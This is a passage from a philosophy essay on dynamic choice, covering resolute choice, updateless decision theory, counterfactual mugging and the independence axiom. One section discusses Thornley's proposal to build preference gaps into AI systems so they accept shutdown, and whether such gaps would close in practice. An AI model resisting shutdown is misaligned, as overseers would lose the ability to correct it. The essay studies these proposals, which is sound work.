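The chooser initially ranks the plan to bet on blue highest, because it wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix. Once she learns that the ball is not green, she prefers to bet on amber, because there may be no blue balls at all. A naive chooser keeps the right to bet and then bets on amber, a plan worth 1/3 by her initial ranking. A sophisticated chooser takes the safe option, worth 1/2, and a resolute chooser keeps to the plan to bet on blue, worth 2/3.

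Hill thinks the usual diagnosis of such cases is mistaken, because dynamic consistency applies to the tree the agent herself has in mind, including everything she thinks she might learn. If she expects to learn only whether the ball is green, he argues, her set of priors must be rectangular. An agent who keeps the preference for blue must be picturing a different tree, perhaps one in which she might learn nothing.

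This removes the clash, but it seems too strong a requirement in the urn case. To make the set rectangular, she would have to include a prior on which every ball is amber, although she knows that exactly 30 are. The plan to bet on blue would then be worth 0 from the start. A resolute agent can keep both her plan to bet on blue and a set of priors that fits what she knows about the urn.

Resolve can require even more. Bradley and Stefánsson consider an agent who prefers f to g if some event happens and also if it doesn't, but prefers g to f overall. Suppose the share of red balls in an urn of red and black balls is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. After a fair coin toss, whichever way it lands, the agent can take $40 or bet on a colour to win $100. A maxmin agent values either bet at only $30 after the toss, so she prefers the $40.

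Before the toss, she can plan to bet on red after heads and black after tails. Her overall chance of winning is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½ whatever the share of red *q*, so the plan is worth 50. If she is resolute, she bets, acting against her de novo preference whichever way the coin lands. A sophisticated maxmin agent takes the $40 instead. The prior-based rule rejects the $40, as resolute choice does, because on any single prior at least one colour has a chance of ½ or more.

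### Preferences with gaps

The maxmin agent can still compare any two plans. Another agent with the same information about the original gamble might prefer one plan to another only if it does better for every value of *q* from 0.3 to 0.7. She prefers to gamble when s is below 30 and to play safe when s is above 70. When s is between 30 and 70, gambling does better for some values of *q* and playing safe does better for others, so she prefers neither plan and may follow either.

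Her preferences are incomplete. If she were indifferent between the plans, raising s from 50 to 51 would make her prefer the safe one, but it doesn't. Economists often assume that preferences are complete, but Kollin thinks completeness is "clearly not a requirement of rationality". The construction above also works with incomplete preferences, since it needs only a set of acceptable plans. Cohesive decision theory gives every strategy an expected utility, so any two strategies can be compared.

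A common worry is that such gaps let people lose money by their own choices. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the agent has a claim to $50. Someone offers to swap the claim for the gamble, and then the gamble for $49. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up a dollar poorer.

Elliott Thornley proposed designing AI systems with preference gaps so that they would be willing to shut down. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with such gaps follow strictly dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which he wrote during a 2023 research programme on AI alignment, Petersen argues that these agents need not follow such strategies.

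He starts from "Strong Maximality", a rule in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, the agent removes any option that she likes strictly less than another, and then any remaining option that she considers exactly as good as a removed one. The rule always leaves her something to choose only if her preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

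When she is about to swap the gamble for $49, this rule still permits her to swap or to keep the gamble, because she has no preference between them. Petersen's "Dynamic Strong Maximality" also requires her to avoid, among the plans acceptable to her now, any that was strictly worse than another plan she could have followed earlier. She could have kept the $50, which is strictly better than $49, so she keeps the gamble.

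This gives up some separability, because an agent could take the $49 if she faced the same choice with no history. But it is less demanding than McClennen's resolute choice, because she never has to act against a present preference.

Petersen assumes precise probabilities, so any gaps in an agent's preferences come from what she values. He proves that a naive chooser who follows his rule never carries out a plan that was strictly worse than another available one, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem breaks this condition, because what she would do on seeing the money affects whether it is there. For sophisticated choosers who follow his rule, the result holds without the condition. He omits a formal derivation for resolute choosers, because by construction they never carry out a plan that was suboptimal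 from an earlier standpoint.

Petersen's assumption of precise probabilities matters because gaps that come from unknown chances can cause trouble even for an agent who satisfies DC. In the red-and-black example, an agent with gaps may accept both the plan to take $40 after heads and bet on red after tails, and the plan to bet on red after heads and take $40 after tails, since no other plan is better than either for every *q*. If she follows the first plan after heads and the second after tails, she takes the $40 either way. But $40 for sure is worse, for every *q*, than the betting plan worth 50. DC doesn't prevent this, because it considers each choice point separately. To avoid it, she has to settle on one of the plans she accepts and stick to it.

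Petersen also considers whether his rule would make the gaps disappear in practice, since an agent who always ends up choosing one way may act like someone with complete preferences. He replies that what she chooses is different from what she was permitted to choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards one, we can predict where it will end up, but either was permissible when it set off.

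He proves a further limit on how far the gaps can close for agents who don't know what options will come up. None close if no new options appear, and if some do, the limit depends on the number of mutually incomparable options. One objection, made in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that his rule only moves the loss of the gaps to the first step. This is a serious worry for someone who wants an AI's later behaviour to remain open, as Thornley's proposal may require. It matters less for comparing theories of rational choice, where the agent with s at 50 may adopt either plan without breaking any requirement.

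Petersen says that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness". But Petersen's resolute agent may face several plans she cannot compare, whereas Dai's formula gives each plan an expected utility.

### The mugging under other rankings

Counterfactual mugging shows why the difference matters for updateless decision theory. With utility linear in money, an agent who maximises expected utility from her prior pays Omega when Z exceeds 100. With r(p) = p², the policy of paying, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining Z, is worth

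−100 + 0.25 × (Z + 100) = 0.25Z − 75,

so she pays only when Z exceeds 300.

If Z is 250, paying is worth 75 by expected utility and −12.5 by the risk-weighted rule. Both calculations evaluate the whole policy from before the toss with the same probabilities, so the policy standpoint alone doesn't determine whether the agent should pay.

This disagreement disappears with Nesov's original prize of $10,000, because the risk-weighted agent also pays. She would refuse only if she gave a probability of one half a weight below about 0.0099. An agent who ranks policies by their worst outcome refuses however large the prize is, because a policy of paying could leave her $100 poorer.

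The ranking of plans also depends on the agent's utility function. Suppose she has $1,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. She then maximises expected utility from the prior by paying when 900 × (1,000 + Z) > 1,000², or when Z is above about $111. Dai's theory allows this variation because it doesn't specify how much she should value money.

Uncertainty about Omega separates the rankings further. Suppose Z is $10,000 and the agent knows only that Omega's predictions are right with some probability between 0.5 and 0.9, whichever policy she has:

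| Policy | Value if accuracy is 0.5 | Value if accuracy is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 2,450 | 4,450 |
| Refuse if asked | 2,500 | 500 |

The maxmin agent pays, because her worst case is 2,450 if she pays and 500 if she refuses. The agent with gaps may do either, since refusing is slightly better at one end of the range and paying is much better at the other. For someone with a single prior, the earlier threshold of 50.5% applies to her average estimate of Omega's accuracy.

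Dai's formula requires an agent with linear utility to pay when the prize Z is $250. But he adopted expected utility only provisionally in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, so an updateless theory could rank policies differently. The risk-weighted agent would refuse to pay for that prize both before the toss and after hearing "tails". She has kept to her plan, so anyone who thinks she should pay must object to how she ranked the policies.

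## What would turn consistency over plans into expected utility

Someone who thinks the risk-weighted agent should pay Omega for a $250 prize needs a reason why the agent should rank plans by expected utility, and a requirement to keep to her plan doesn't provide one. If an agent maximises expected utility, her later choices will usually agree with her plan. Proving the converse, that an agent whose choices agree with her plan must maximise expected utility, requires stronger premises, and a resolute chooser can reject some of them.

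### From expected utility to agreement

Suppose an agent will observe exactly one of E₁, …, Eₖ and then act. A plan f assigns an act f(Eᵢ) to each observation. By her prior P, its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · [ Σ_w P(w | Eᵢ) · u(w, f(Eᵢ)) ]

where w ranges over the ways the world might be and u(w, a) is the utility of doing a in w. Each bracket is the expected utility she would calculate for f(Eᵢ) after conditionalising on Eᵢ. As with the used car, each act appears in only one bracket, so improving one part of the plan never worsens another. After every observation, the best plan therefore prescribes an act that she will then judge best. If she faces several choices in a row, the same reasoning applies from the last one backwards.

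The derivation depends on several conditions:

- **Positive probability.** If she gives Eᵢ no chance, what she plans to do after it adds nothing to the sum. A best plan can then include a terrible act there, and she will want to depart from it if Eᵢ happens after all.
- **Stable utilities.** She has to use the same u at both times, which Hammond's potential addict doesn't.
- **Perfect recall.** At each choice she has to remember what she has seen and done.
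- **Chances that do not depend on the plan.** P(Eᵢ) and P(w | Eᵢ) have to be the same whichever plan she adopts.
- **Free combination.** She has to be able to combine any act after one observation with any act after another. Meacham's baseball bettor couldn't, because no announcement could come true if she let her bets vary with it.

A predictor breaks the fourth condition. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does on tails also determines what she gets on heads, so the same act appears in two terms of the sum. Paying lowers the tails term by 50 and raises the heads term by Z/2. After she conditionalises on tails, only the loss remains. With transparent boxes, the plan changes the probability of the observation. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the first box is full with probability 0.99 for someone who always takes only that box and 0.01 for someone who always takes both.

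A causal decision theorist may think the predictor acted before her plan could have any influence. She then gives a full box the same probability under either plan, so the sum still splits into separate terms, and she plans to take both boxes and does. Whether a predictor causes a conflict therefore depends partly on what the agent thinks her plan can affect.

### A driver who forgets

Forgetting can cause a conflict even without a predictor. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea 2024) discusses it. A man's route home has two identical exits, and at the second he won't remember whether he has passed the first. The first exit leads to a frightening road, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1.

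Before he sets off, he can plan only to continue at every exit or to leave at every exit. Continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, so he plans to continue. Then he sees an exit. If he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, leaving now is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon his plan.

He might do better by randomising. If he continues with probability π at each exit, his plan is worth π² + 4π(1 − π), which is highest at π = 2/3. Milano and Perea argue that the conflict remains. On seeing an exit, he gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first, so leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, while driving past both exits is worth only 1. But this comparison assumes that if he continues now, he will also continue at the other exit. If he would still randomise there, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to change his plan.

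Milano and Perea also change the example so that the driver reasons about his own absent-mindedness. He may be absent-minded at neither exit, one or both, and he drives past any exit where he is. Planning to continue is always worth 1. Planning to leave gets him home if he is absent-minded only at the first exit, and to the motel if he is absent-minded at both. If these two cases have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, planning to leave is worth 1.3. When he notices an exit, he can rule out having been absent-minded at both, so the value of leaving rises to 1.2 / 0.9, or about 1.33, and he still prefers to leave. Both plans have the same result in the case he has ruled out, so removing it cannot reverse his preference.

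Another of their solutions keeps the original memory loss. In it he continues with a probability of about 0.53, and they argue that this solution is also consistent over time. So agreement may still be possible without perfect recall, but it is no longer guaranteed.

### From agreement to independence

Conversely, McClennen's four conditions imply independence. Let A and B be any two options, Q another prize, and *p* a positive probability. With probability *p*, the agent reaches a choice between A and B, and otherwise she gets Q.

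1. By simple reduction (SR) and normal-form/extensive-form coincidence (NEC), the plan to take A is acceptable if and only if the prospect *p*A + (1 − *p*)Q is acceptable when the alternative is *p*B + (1 − *p*)Q.
2. By dynamic consistency (DC), that plan is acceptable if and only if taking A is acceptable once she reaches the choice.
3. By separability (SEP), taking A is acceptable there if and only if it is acceptable de novo.
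4. By SR again, taking A is acceptable de novo if and only if A is acceptable when the alternative is B.

Together these give

A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)Q ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)Q,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". This is the independence axiom.

Lotito explains that Machina divides the axiom into two parts. Under "mixture separability", mixing A and B with the same third prize doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Under "replacement separability", swapping that third prize for another doesn't change the ranking. Allais's choices violate replacement separability, because people switch when the third prize changes from $1 million to nothing. The $2,400 example violates mixture separability, because people switch when they have only a 34% chance of facing the choice instead of facing it directly.

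### Hammond's theorem

In 1988, Hammond proved a more general result. He fixes a finite set of possible states and considers every finite decision tree that one can build from them, with a positive probability on every chance branch. The agent's behaviour must cover all of these trees and satisfy two premises:

- **Consequentialism.** The consequences she may end up with depend only on which consequences the tree makes available, not on the order of its steps.
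- **Consistency in subtrees.** From any choice point, she behaves as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

(Machina uses "consequentialism" for something closer to the second premise.) Hammond shows that such an agent must have a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If her ranking is also continuous, so that sufficiently small changes in probability never reverse a strict preference, then her choices given any information maximise the expected value of some utility function. Further assumptions are needed to show that the same function applies whatever she learns.

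A theorem about trees can rule out gaps in preferences, as the earlier example shows. The agent has no preference between a gamble and $50, or between the gamble and $51. Offered all three at once, she might take the gamble or the $51, but never the $50. Suppose instead that she can either take the $51 or move on to a choice between the gamble and the $50. She may move on, intending to gamble. At the second choice, consistency in subtrees lets her take the $50, because she could take it if that were the whole problem. So she can end up with the $50, which she would have rejected in the one-step version, and this violates consequentialism. Petersen's rule prevents this by requiring her to take into account the $51 she passed up, but it violates consistency in subtrees.

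The naive and sophisticated choosers also violate consequentialism. At Raiffa's urn with Q at nothing, both end up with a prospect they would reject in a one-step choice. The resolute chooser satisfies consequentialism but violates consistency in subtrees, which is another name for SEP, so Hammond's proof is valid but doesn't apply to her.

If she refuses, she still has to justify choosing differently after drawing a white ball depending on whether Q was $1 million or nothing, even though her two options are the same in both cases. This applies whether she relies on willpower or has preferences like those of Machina's agent.

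### A weaker demand on resolute choosers

One could ask a resolute chooser for something less than SEP. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, consider a woman who will invest in either a wind farm or a small nuclear reactor after a presidential election. She ranks her four plans as follows:

| Rank | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins |
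|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind farm | Wind farm |
| 2 | Reactor | Wind farm |
| 3 | Reactor | Reactor |
| 4 | Wind farm | Reactor |

After a Republican win, she prefers whichever project, the wind farm or the reactor, she plans to choose after a Democratic win. Her preference in one branch therefore depends on her plan for the other. This violates Leonard Savage's postulate P2, his counterpart to independence for cases where the probabilities aren't given.

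Grant and colleagues suppose that, after the election, she compares her options while holding fixed her plan for the other result, which they call "resolute conditioning". She will then want to carry out any plan that she ranked highest, whatever her ranking looks like. They acknowledge that this is close to true by definition.

They then ask whether she could be content with her choice after each result and still have a plan that isn't the best. With the ranking above, she couldn't, because the top plan is the only one she can't improve by changing a single branch. But if the second and third plans swapped places, she could. If she planned to choose the reactor whoever wins, changing either branch alone would make the plan worse, even though changing both would give her the top plan.

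Grant and colleagues prove that agents who use resolute conditioning avoid this trap in every tree if and only if their preferences are "decomposable". This means that, for any two plans a and b, if a is at least as good as the plan that switches to b only when some event happens, and at least as good as the plan that switches to b only when it doesn't, then a is at least as good as b.

Decomposability is strictly weaker than P2, and the woman's original ranking satisfies it. A resolute chooser can therefore accept decomposability and still not maximise expected utility. If she rejects it, she loses the convenience of finding her best plan by improving one branch at a time.

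### What prior-based rules can keep of the argument

Hammond's theorem is also awkward for the prior-based theories, because they violate SEP. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays Omega after hearing "tails", but she would refuse if a stranger asked her for $100 with no coin or prediction in the background. Her choice therefore differs from her de novo choice, which violates SEP. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory violates SEP too, so its defenders can't appeal to SEP to tell someone with Allais's preferences that she must obey independence.

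They could retreat to the weaker principle that an agent may ignore a branch if nothing in it depends on her present choice. In the mugging, her prize on heads depends on whether she pays on tails, so the heads branch still counts. At Raiffa's urn, the prize for an orange ball is the same whatever she does with a white one, so she may ignore the orange branch. The weaker principle is enough for the four-step derivation of independence, which uses only trees like the urn. SR and NEC then extend the result to trees with predictors, where the policy of paying is an even chance of losing $100 or gaining Z.

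This seems the most promising way to defend expected utility alongside UDT. It isn't ad hoc, because the updateless agent has an ordinary reason to consider the heads branch, since her choice affects what happens there.

But the weaker principle is an additional claim about what should matter to an agent and does not follow from consistency. Machina's agent denies it, since she thinks a risk can matter to her preferences even if her choice did not affect it. Her position has no more drawbacks here than it did against Hammond's argument, though the fact that the heads branch matters in the mugging does not support it.

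### Axioms for whole plans

One could also impose axioms directly on the ranking of plans, without considering later choices. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists four that together entail expected utility for prospects with finitely many outcomes: completeness, transitivity, a form of independence, and continuity. These axioms descend from the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A resolute chooser who accepts SR and NEC already ranks plans by their prospects, so adding these axioms would make her maximise expected utility.

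This approach doesn't need SEP, so someone who pays Omega can use it. But it assumes independence instead of deriving it. Lotito reports that the economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by saying that a third prize should have no "contaminating" effect on the ranking of the original two. The agent will get either the third prize or one of the other two, so the prizes never combine as ingredients in a meal might.

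Someone with Allais's preferences can answer that certainty is a feature of a whole plan. Taking A guarantees her a million when Q is $1 million but doesn't guarantee her any money when Q is nothing, so in the second case she no longer has that reason to choose A. Her choices can still be consistent with her plans, but she has to give up the idea that she can value a plan by adding up separate values for its possible outcomes.

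Gustafsson defends the axioms by arguing that anyone who violates them is open to a money pump. How well such arguments work against resolute choosers depends on whether an agent should follow her plan after learning more. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity, which he admits is not quite a money pump, assumes all three. So an agent with incomplete preferences can block them all by resisting the argument for completeness, but she then has to accept that her preferences sometimes won't determine which plan to follow.

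Savage's axioms apply to acts that assign an outcome to every state of the world, so they can apply to plans too. Savage motivated his axiom P2 with the sure-thing principle. Roughly, if an agent would prefer one act to another whether she learned that an event happened or that it didn't, she should prefer that act before she learns which.

Applied carelessly, this principle seems to require her to plan to take both transparent boxes, because taking both gets her $1,000 more whether she sees that the first box is full or empty. But UDT and the evidential cohesive rule require her to plan to take only one.

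Their defenders can point out that Savage's states have to be independent of the agent's acts, and by their lights "the first box is full" is not. They can use "the forecast is right" instead:

| Plan, whatever she sees | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the first box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither plan is better in both columns, so the sure-thing principle no longer decides between them. If the forecast is right 99% of the time under either plan, taking one box has the higher expected utility. But to choose these states, she first had to decide which facts depend on her plan, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about that in a way Savage's axioms don't settle. The axioms also give a resolute chooser no new reason to accept P2, which the investor above violates without wanting to depart from her best plan.

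### Choosing one's own decision rule

Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek argued in 2025 that risk-weighted rules can undermine themselves when an agent must choose a decision rule. Suppose, for example, that someone offers an agent three bets on a fair coin, one after another, and she sees each result before the next offer. Each bet wins $2 or loses $1. Her utility is linear in money, and she weights probabilities by r(p) = p².

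Judged alone, a bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so she refuses it. If she judges each offer afresh, she refuses all three and gets nothing. Someone who maximises expected utility accepts all three, which gives a 1/8 chance of $6, a 3/8 chance of $3, a 3/8 chance of nothing and a 1/8 chance of losing $3. Before the first bet, the risk-weighted value of that prospect is

−3 + 3 × (7/8)² + 3 × (1/2)² + 3 × (1/8)² ≈ 0.09.

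This is more than the 0 she expects from using her own rule. If she could use her risk-weighted rule to choose which of the two rules would govern all three decisions, she would choose expected utility.

A resolute chooser doesn't have to change rules. She ranks her complete plans for the three bets by the risk-weighted rule and carries out the best one, which is worth at least as much as accepting every bet. Meacham's rule recommends itself for a similar reason, because its followers carry out a strategy they rank highest.

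But to escape in this way, she needs a single plan that covers all three bets. If she makes a new plan for each bet, she will refuse them again. And if she doesn't know which bets she will face, she needs something as broad as Meacham's comprehensive strategies. With a plan that broad, her caution has less effect on small, independent bets. If there are ten of them instead of three, accepting them all has a risk-weighted value of about 2.36, so even a cautious agent has good reason to accept most of them. She can still be cautious about a single large risk, because nothing else in her plan balances it out.

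Brian Weatherson considers problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. He holds that if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then X must be the rational thing to do when the agent gets there. He argues that this implies r(p) = p, which reduces Buchak's rule to expected utility.

Two trees show how such a requirement can have this effect. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. A gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome is worth r(p) de novo, so the agent is indifferent between it and a sure outcome with utility r(p). In the first tree, she reaches this choice with probability *q* and otherwise gets the worst outcome. Evaluated from the start, the plan to gamble is worth r(pq), and the plan to take the sure outcome is worth r(p) · r(q). For her plan to match her de novo choice in every such tree, these values must be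 equal, so r(p) = pᵏ for some positive k.

Now suppose that she gets the best outcome if she doesn't reach the choice, and let *p* and *q* both be 1/2. Planning to gamble is worth (3/4)ᵏ, and planning to take the sure outcome is worth 2 · (1/2)ᵏ − (1/4)ᵏ. Setting these equal and multiplying by 4ᵏ gives

3ᵏ + 1 = 2 · 2ᵏ.

For k = 2, the left side is 10 and the right side is 8. The only positive solution is k = 1, so r(p) = p.

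A resolute chooser can object that the calculation compares her plan with her de novo choice, the one she would make with no history. She plans to do X and then does X, so she satisfies Weatherson's principle as worded. The principle rules out her attitude to risk only if the rational act at the later point is her de novo choice, and that assumption is SEP. She can say that "What should I do if I get there?" is about part of a larger gamble, while the de novo question is about a separate gamble. Refusing to treat these as the same question costs her no money. Weatherson accepts that violating his principle leads to no sure loss, only to what he regards as an inconsistency. Someone who pays Omega has to distinguish the two questions as well, so she can't use the argument against a resolute chooser either.

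### Updatelessness and the independence axiom

Some people see updatelessness as a reason to give up independence altogether. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. Bob would love California, and for Alice it would be about as good as Boston.

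Garrabrant's rule calculates an expected utility for each of them and then takes the geometric mean, which favours plans that treat them both reasonably well. With equal weights, one can simply multiply the two numbers. Suppose that California is worth 0.3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the other cities have the values in the first two rows:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
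| Boston | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.295 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.258 |

Their choices violate independence. If California is not an option, they choose Boston. But if they have an 80% chance of going to California, they plan on Atlanta as the alternative, because the plan has already benefited Bob.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit them by offering, once Bob's job falls through, to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, which they would apparently accept. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse because they are updateless. They still give weight to the possibility in which Bob got his job, and they are content with Atlanta. He thinks one person can reasonably treat her own different kinds of preference the same way.

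I think this weakens the case for independence, but only by removing one argument for it. The couple would also be safe from this trade if they ranked their plans by expected utility and stuck to the best one. A defender of independence could reply, as with Machina's mother and her two children, that moving to Atlanta after Bob had a good chance at his job is a different outcome from moving there when he had none. That reply is plausible when fairness is at stake, but anyone who allows such distinctions freely can make almost any choice fit expected utility.

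*On The Independence Axiom*, a post by another critic, goes further, claiming that agents can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that research on updateless decision theory is converging on the same view. It favours ergodicity economics, which ranks gambles by how fast wealth would grow if they were repeated. Suppose a bet multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Her expected wealth rises by 5% each round, but over many rounds her wealth tends to shrink, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6). An agent following the growth rule would therefore reject the bet.

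But maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function gives the same verdict, and it satisfies independence. A conflict appears only when we compare environments in which wealth grows in different ways. The claim about convergence also seems too strong, because an updateless agent could either violate independence or maximise expected utility. Garrabrant's couple are updateless and violate independence, whereas Dai's and Meacham's formulas maximise expected utility.

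Dai himself expressed doubts about the axiom in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). He accepts that it makes sense when the probabilities are of states of the world, but is less sure about indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. Only one result of a coin toss is real, but an agent who doesn't know which of two copies she is knows that both exist, so she may care about the combination of their outcomes. She might prefer a novel to a biography, yet want the two copies to get different books so that they can swap.

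UDT can accommodate that preference. It assigns utilities to complete ways its programs might run, so a single outcome can include what both copies receive. Independence then applies only to probabilities over these outcomes.

Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to accommodate. The axioms offer little help, because they assume that the agent already knows which prospect each plan leads to. Even SR requires her to recognise when two plans have the same chances of the same outcomes, which may take a calculation she hasn't done. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai offers expected utility for this kind of uncertainty only as "a temporary placeholder", so a resolute chooser who rejects expected utility for bets on distant digits of π isn't rejecting anything that Dai claimed to have established.

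## From what standpoint plans are judged, and whether one must have been made

A resolute chooser and a follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) can both rank plans by expected utility and still disagree about what to do. The resolute chooser judges plans from the first point of the decision tree she is in, whereas the UDT follower judges them from her prior, whether or not she was ever in a position to make a plan. These standpoints often coincide, but they can differ in counterfactual mugging.

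### Where the tree begins

In Nesov's version of the mugging, the agent first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails. One can draw her decision tree from that moment or from the toss:

| First point of the tree | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's request | −100 | 0 | Refuse |
| The coin toss | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |

A resolute chooser can refuse in the first tree and pay in the second without violating any of McClennen's conditions. The first tree contains a single choice, so she has no earlier plan to keep or break. His conditions apply to a given tree and don't determine where it should begin.

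McClennen's description of the resolute chooser, which Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, suggests the first tree. This chooser settles on a plan in response to "the totality of prospects that he confronted at the outset" and keeps to it at each later point. Omega's victim learned of the game only after the toss, so she never confronted the toss as a prospect or settled on a plan. On this reading, she may refuse to pay. UDT still requires her to pay, because her prior gives heads a probability of one half.

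The starting point matters even more to a resolute chooser who doesn't maximise expected utility. Take the earlier agent who weights probabilities by r(p) = p². After a coin lands tails, she chooses between s dollars for sure and a fair gamble between $100 and nothing. If the coin had landed heads, she would have received $100. Now add another fair coin before that one, which also pays $100 on heads and leads to the second toss on tails. She gambles if s is below these amounts:

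| First point of the tree | Risk-weighted cutoff | Expected utility cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The choice itself | $25 | $50 |
| The second toss | $41.70 | $50 |
| The first toss | $46.40 | $50 |

If s is 45, the risk-weighted agent takes the money in a tree that starts with the second toss and gambles in one that starts with the first. An expected utility maximiser gambles in both. Where the tree begins matters to the maximiser only if her choice affects other branches, as in the mugging, but it matters to the risk-weighted agent in ordinary gambles too. The risk-weighted agent could always start her tree at the beginning of her life, but then her choice today would depend on every risk she has ever run.

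### Plans nobody made

McClennen could extend his view to people who never made a plan. In a footnote quoted in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he allows that an agent could treat as relevant "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point" if she had considered the matter. On this view, Omega's victim has some reason to pay now if she would have resolved to pay.

This brings resolute choice closer to the prior-based rules, but it leaves two questions open. The first is which earlier point counts. Before the toss, she would have resolved to pay. If she had first considered the matter a second after hearing "tails", she would have resolved to refuse. A causal decision theorist would resolve to pay if she considered the matter before Omega's scan, but would resolve to refuse after it, even if she had not yet heard the result.

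It is also unclear how much the agent's imagined earlier self should know. Her actual earlier self had never heard of Omega. If asked then about strangers demanding $100, she would probably have resolved to refuse them. For her to resolve to pay, we have to imagine that she knew the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. UDT's answer also depends on its prior, as the No-mega case showed, but UDT at least requires a prior from the start.

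Piper argues for a broader kind of hypothetical resolve. McClennen justified resolve by what it saves the agent, such as the resources she would need to bind herself in advance. Piper thinks it needs no such justification, because acting on earlier resolutions keeps the self unified and coherent. On this view, resolute choice is a law that covers possible resolutions as well as actual ones. It requires each choice to be "such that it could have been the outcome of an earlier resolution".

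In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper gives the example of Phoebe, who must decide whether to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital or pay for a limousine. Phoebe has made no resolution about the journey, but she did commit herself to being his friend, and a friend would come along to reassure him. Piper concludes that she must choose as though she had already resolved to drive him.

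The example is persuasive, but mainly because it involves an actual commitment. Omega's victim has made no comparable commitment. She *could* have resolved either to pay or to refuse, so Piper's test as worded permits either choice. McClennen's footnote is more demanding because it depends on what she *would* have resolved.

The footnote also fits poorly with his pragmatic argument. In Jaffray's example, planning to play bold benefits the agent because it makes going in worthwhile. If someone had pushed her in without warning, a plan she never made could not have helped her, and she would have no such reason to play bold. The mugging is different because Omega rewards the disposition to pay, even in people who have never thought about it, so a hypothetical plan can affect the outcome through Omega's prediction.

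Kollin's two readings of McClennen, which he set out in comments under the name SMK, give different results here. If resolve is an internal commitment, someone who never committed has no commitment to keep. If it is sensitivity to what came earlier, the toss might count even though she didn't know about it, because she did run a risk of tails.

### The apple and the bar

Meacham compares his rule with McClennen's theory and with related theories by Michael Bratman and David Gauthier. He says cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment. An agent can follow it when facing a decision she has never thought about before.

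This makes the cohesive rule apply more widely than resolute choice, but also makes it less strict in one respect. In Satan's Apple, the cohesive rule only permits Eve to stop taking pieces, whereas Meacham notes that McClennen's rule requires her to stop if she planned to.

Suppose she planned to take ten pieces, and Satan offers her the eleventh, worth 1/2,048. If she is a resolute chooser, she refuses it, but the cohesive rule lets her switch to a plan to take more pieces, both now and at every later piece.

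McClennen's formal condition of dynamic consistency (DC) is not enough to keep her in the Garden. If she accepted both the ten-piece and the eleven-piece plan at the start, taking the eleventh piece continues a plan she accepted, so DC allows it. The same is true at every later piece if she accepted all the longer finite plans. She stays because she adopted one particular plan and treats it as binding. If Satan had surprised her with the first piece before she had planned anything, resolute choice would not have required her to stop anywhere.

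The rules also differ over an agent who expects to break her plan. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes her local bar but expects to drink there. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to her, going without drinking is worth 10, and going and drinking is worth −50. If she has an 80% chance of drinking, going has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−50) = −38. Under standard decision theory, she should stay at home unless her chance of drinking is below one in six.

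Under the cohesive rule, she should go to the bar however likely she is to drink, because only the utility of 10 for going and not drinking counts. Meacham regards this as one of the rule's counterintuitive consequences.

She knows before she leaves home that she will probably drink, even though the rule tells her not to, and she can still stay home. A rule that ignores this is of little use to her, even though she comes to harm only by disobeying it. Meacham's claim that his rule requires no willpower is true in the sense that anyone can apply it, but following its advice at the bar takes a lot of it.

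A resolute chooser, at least as Piper presents her, is more cautious on this point and rejects plans that she knows she lacks the willpower to keep. The alcoholic therefore goes if she can rely on herself not to drink, and otherwise stays at home, as a sophisticated chooser would.

### When values change

So far, the alcoholic's values have stayed the same. Meacham also describes an agent who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later on. Suppose she has $100. She can give it to charity today, or invest it and have $150 after her values have changed:

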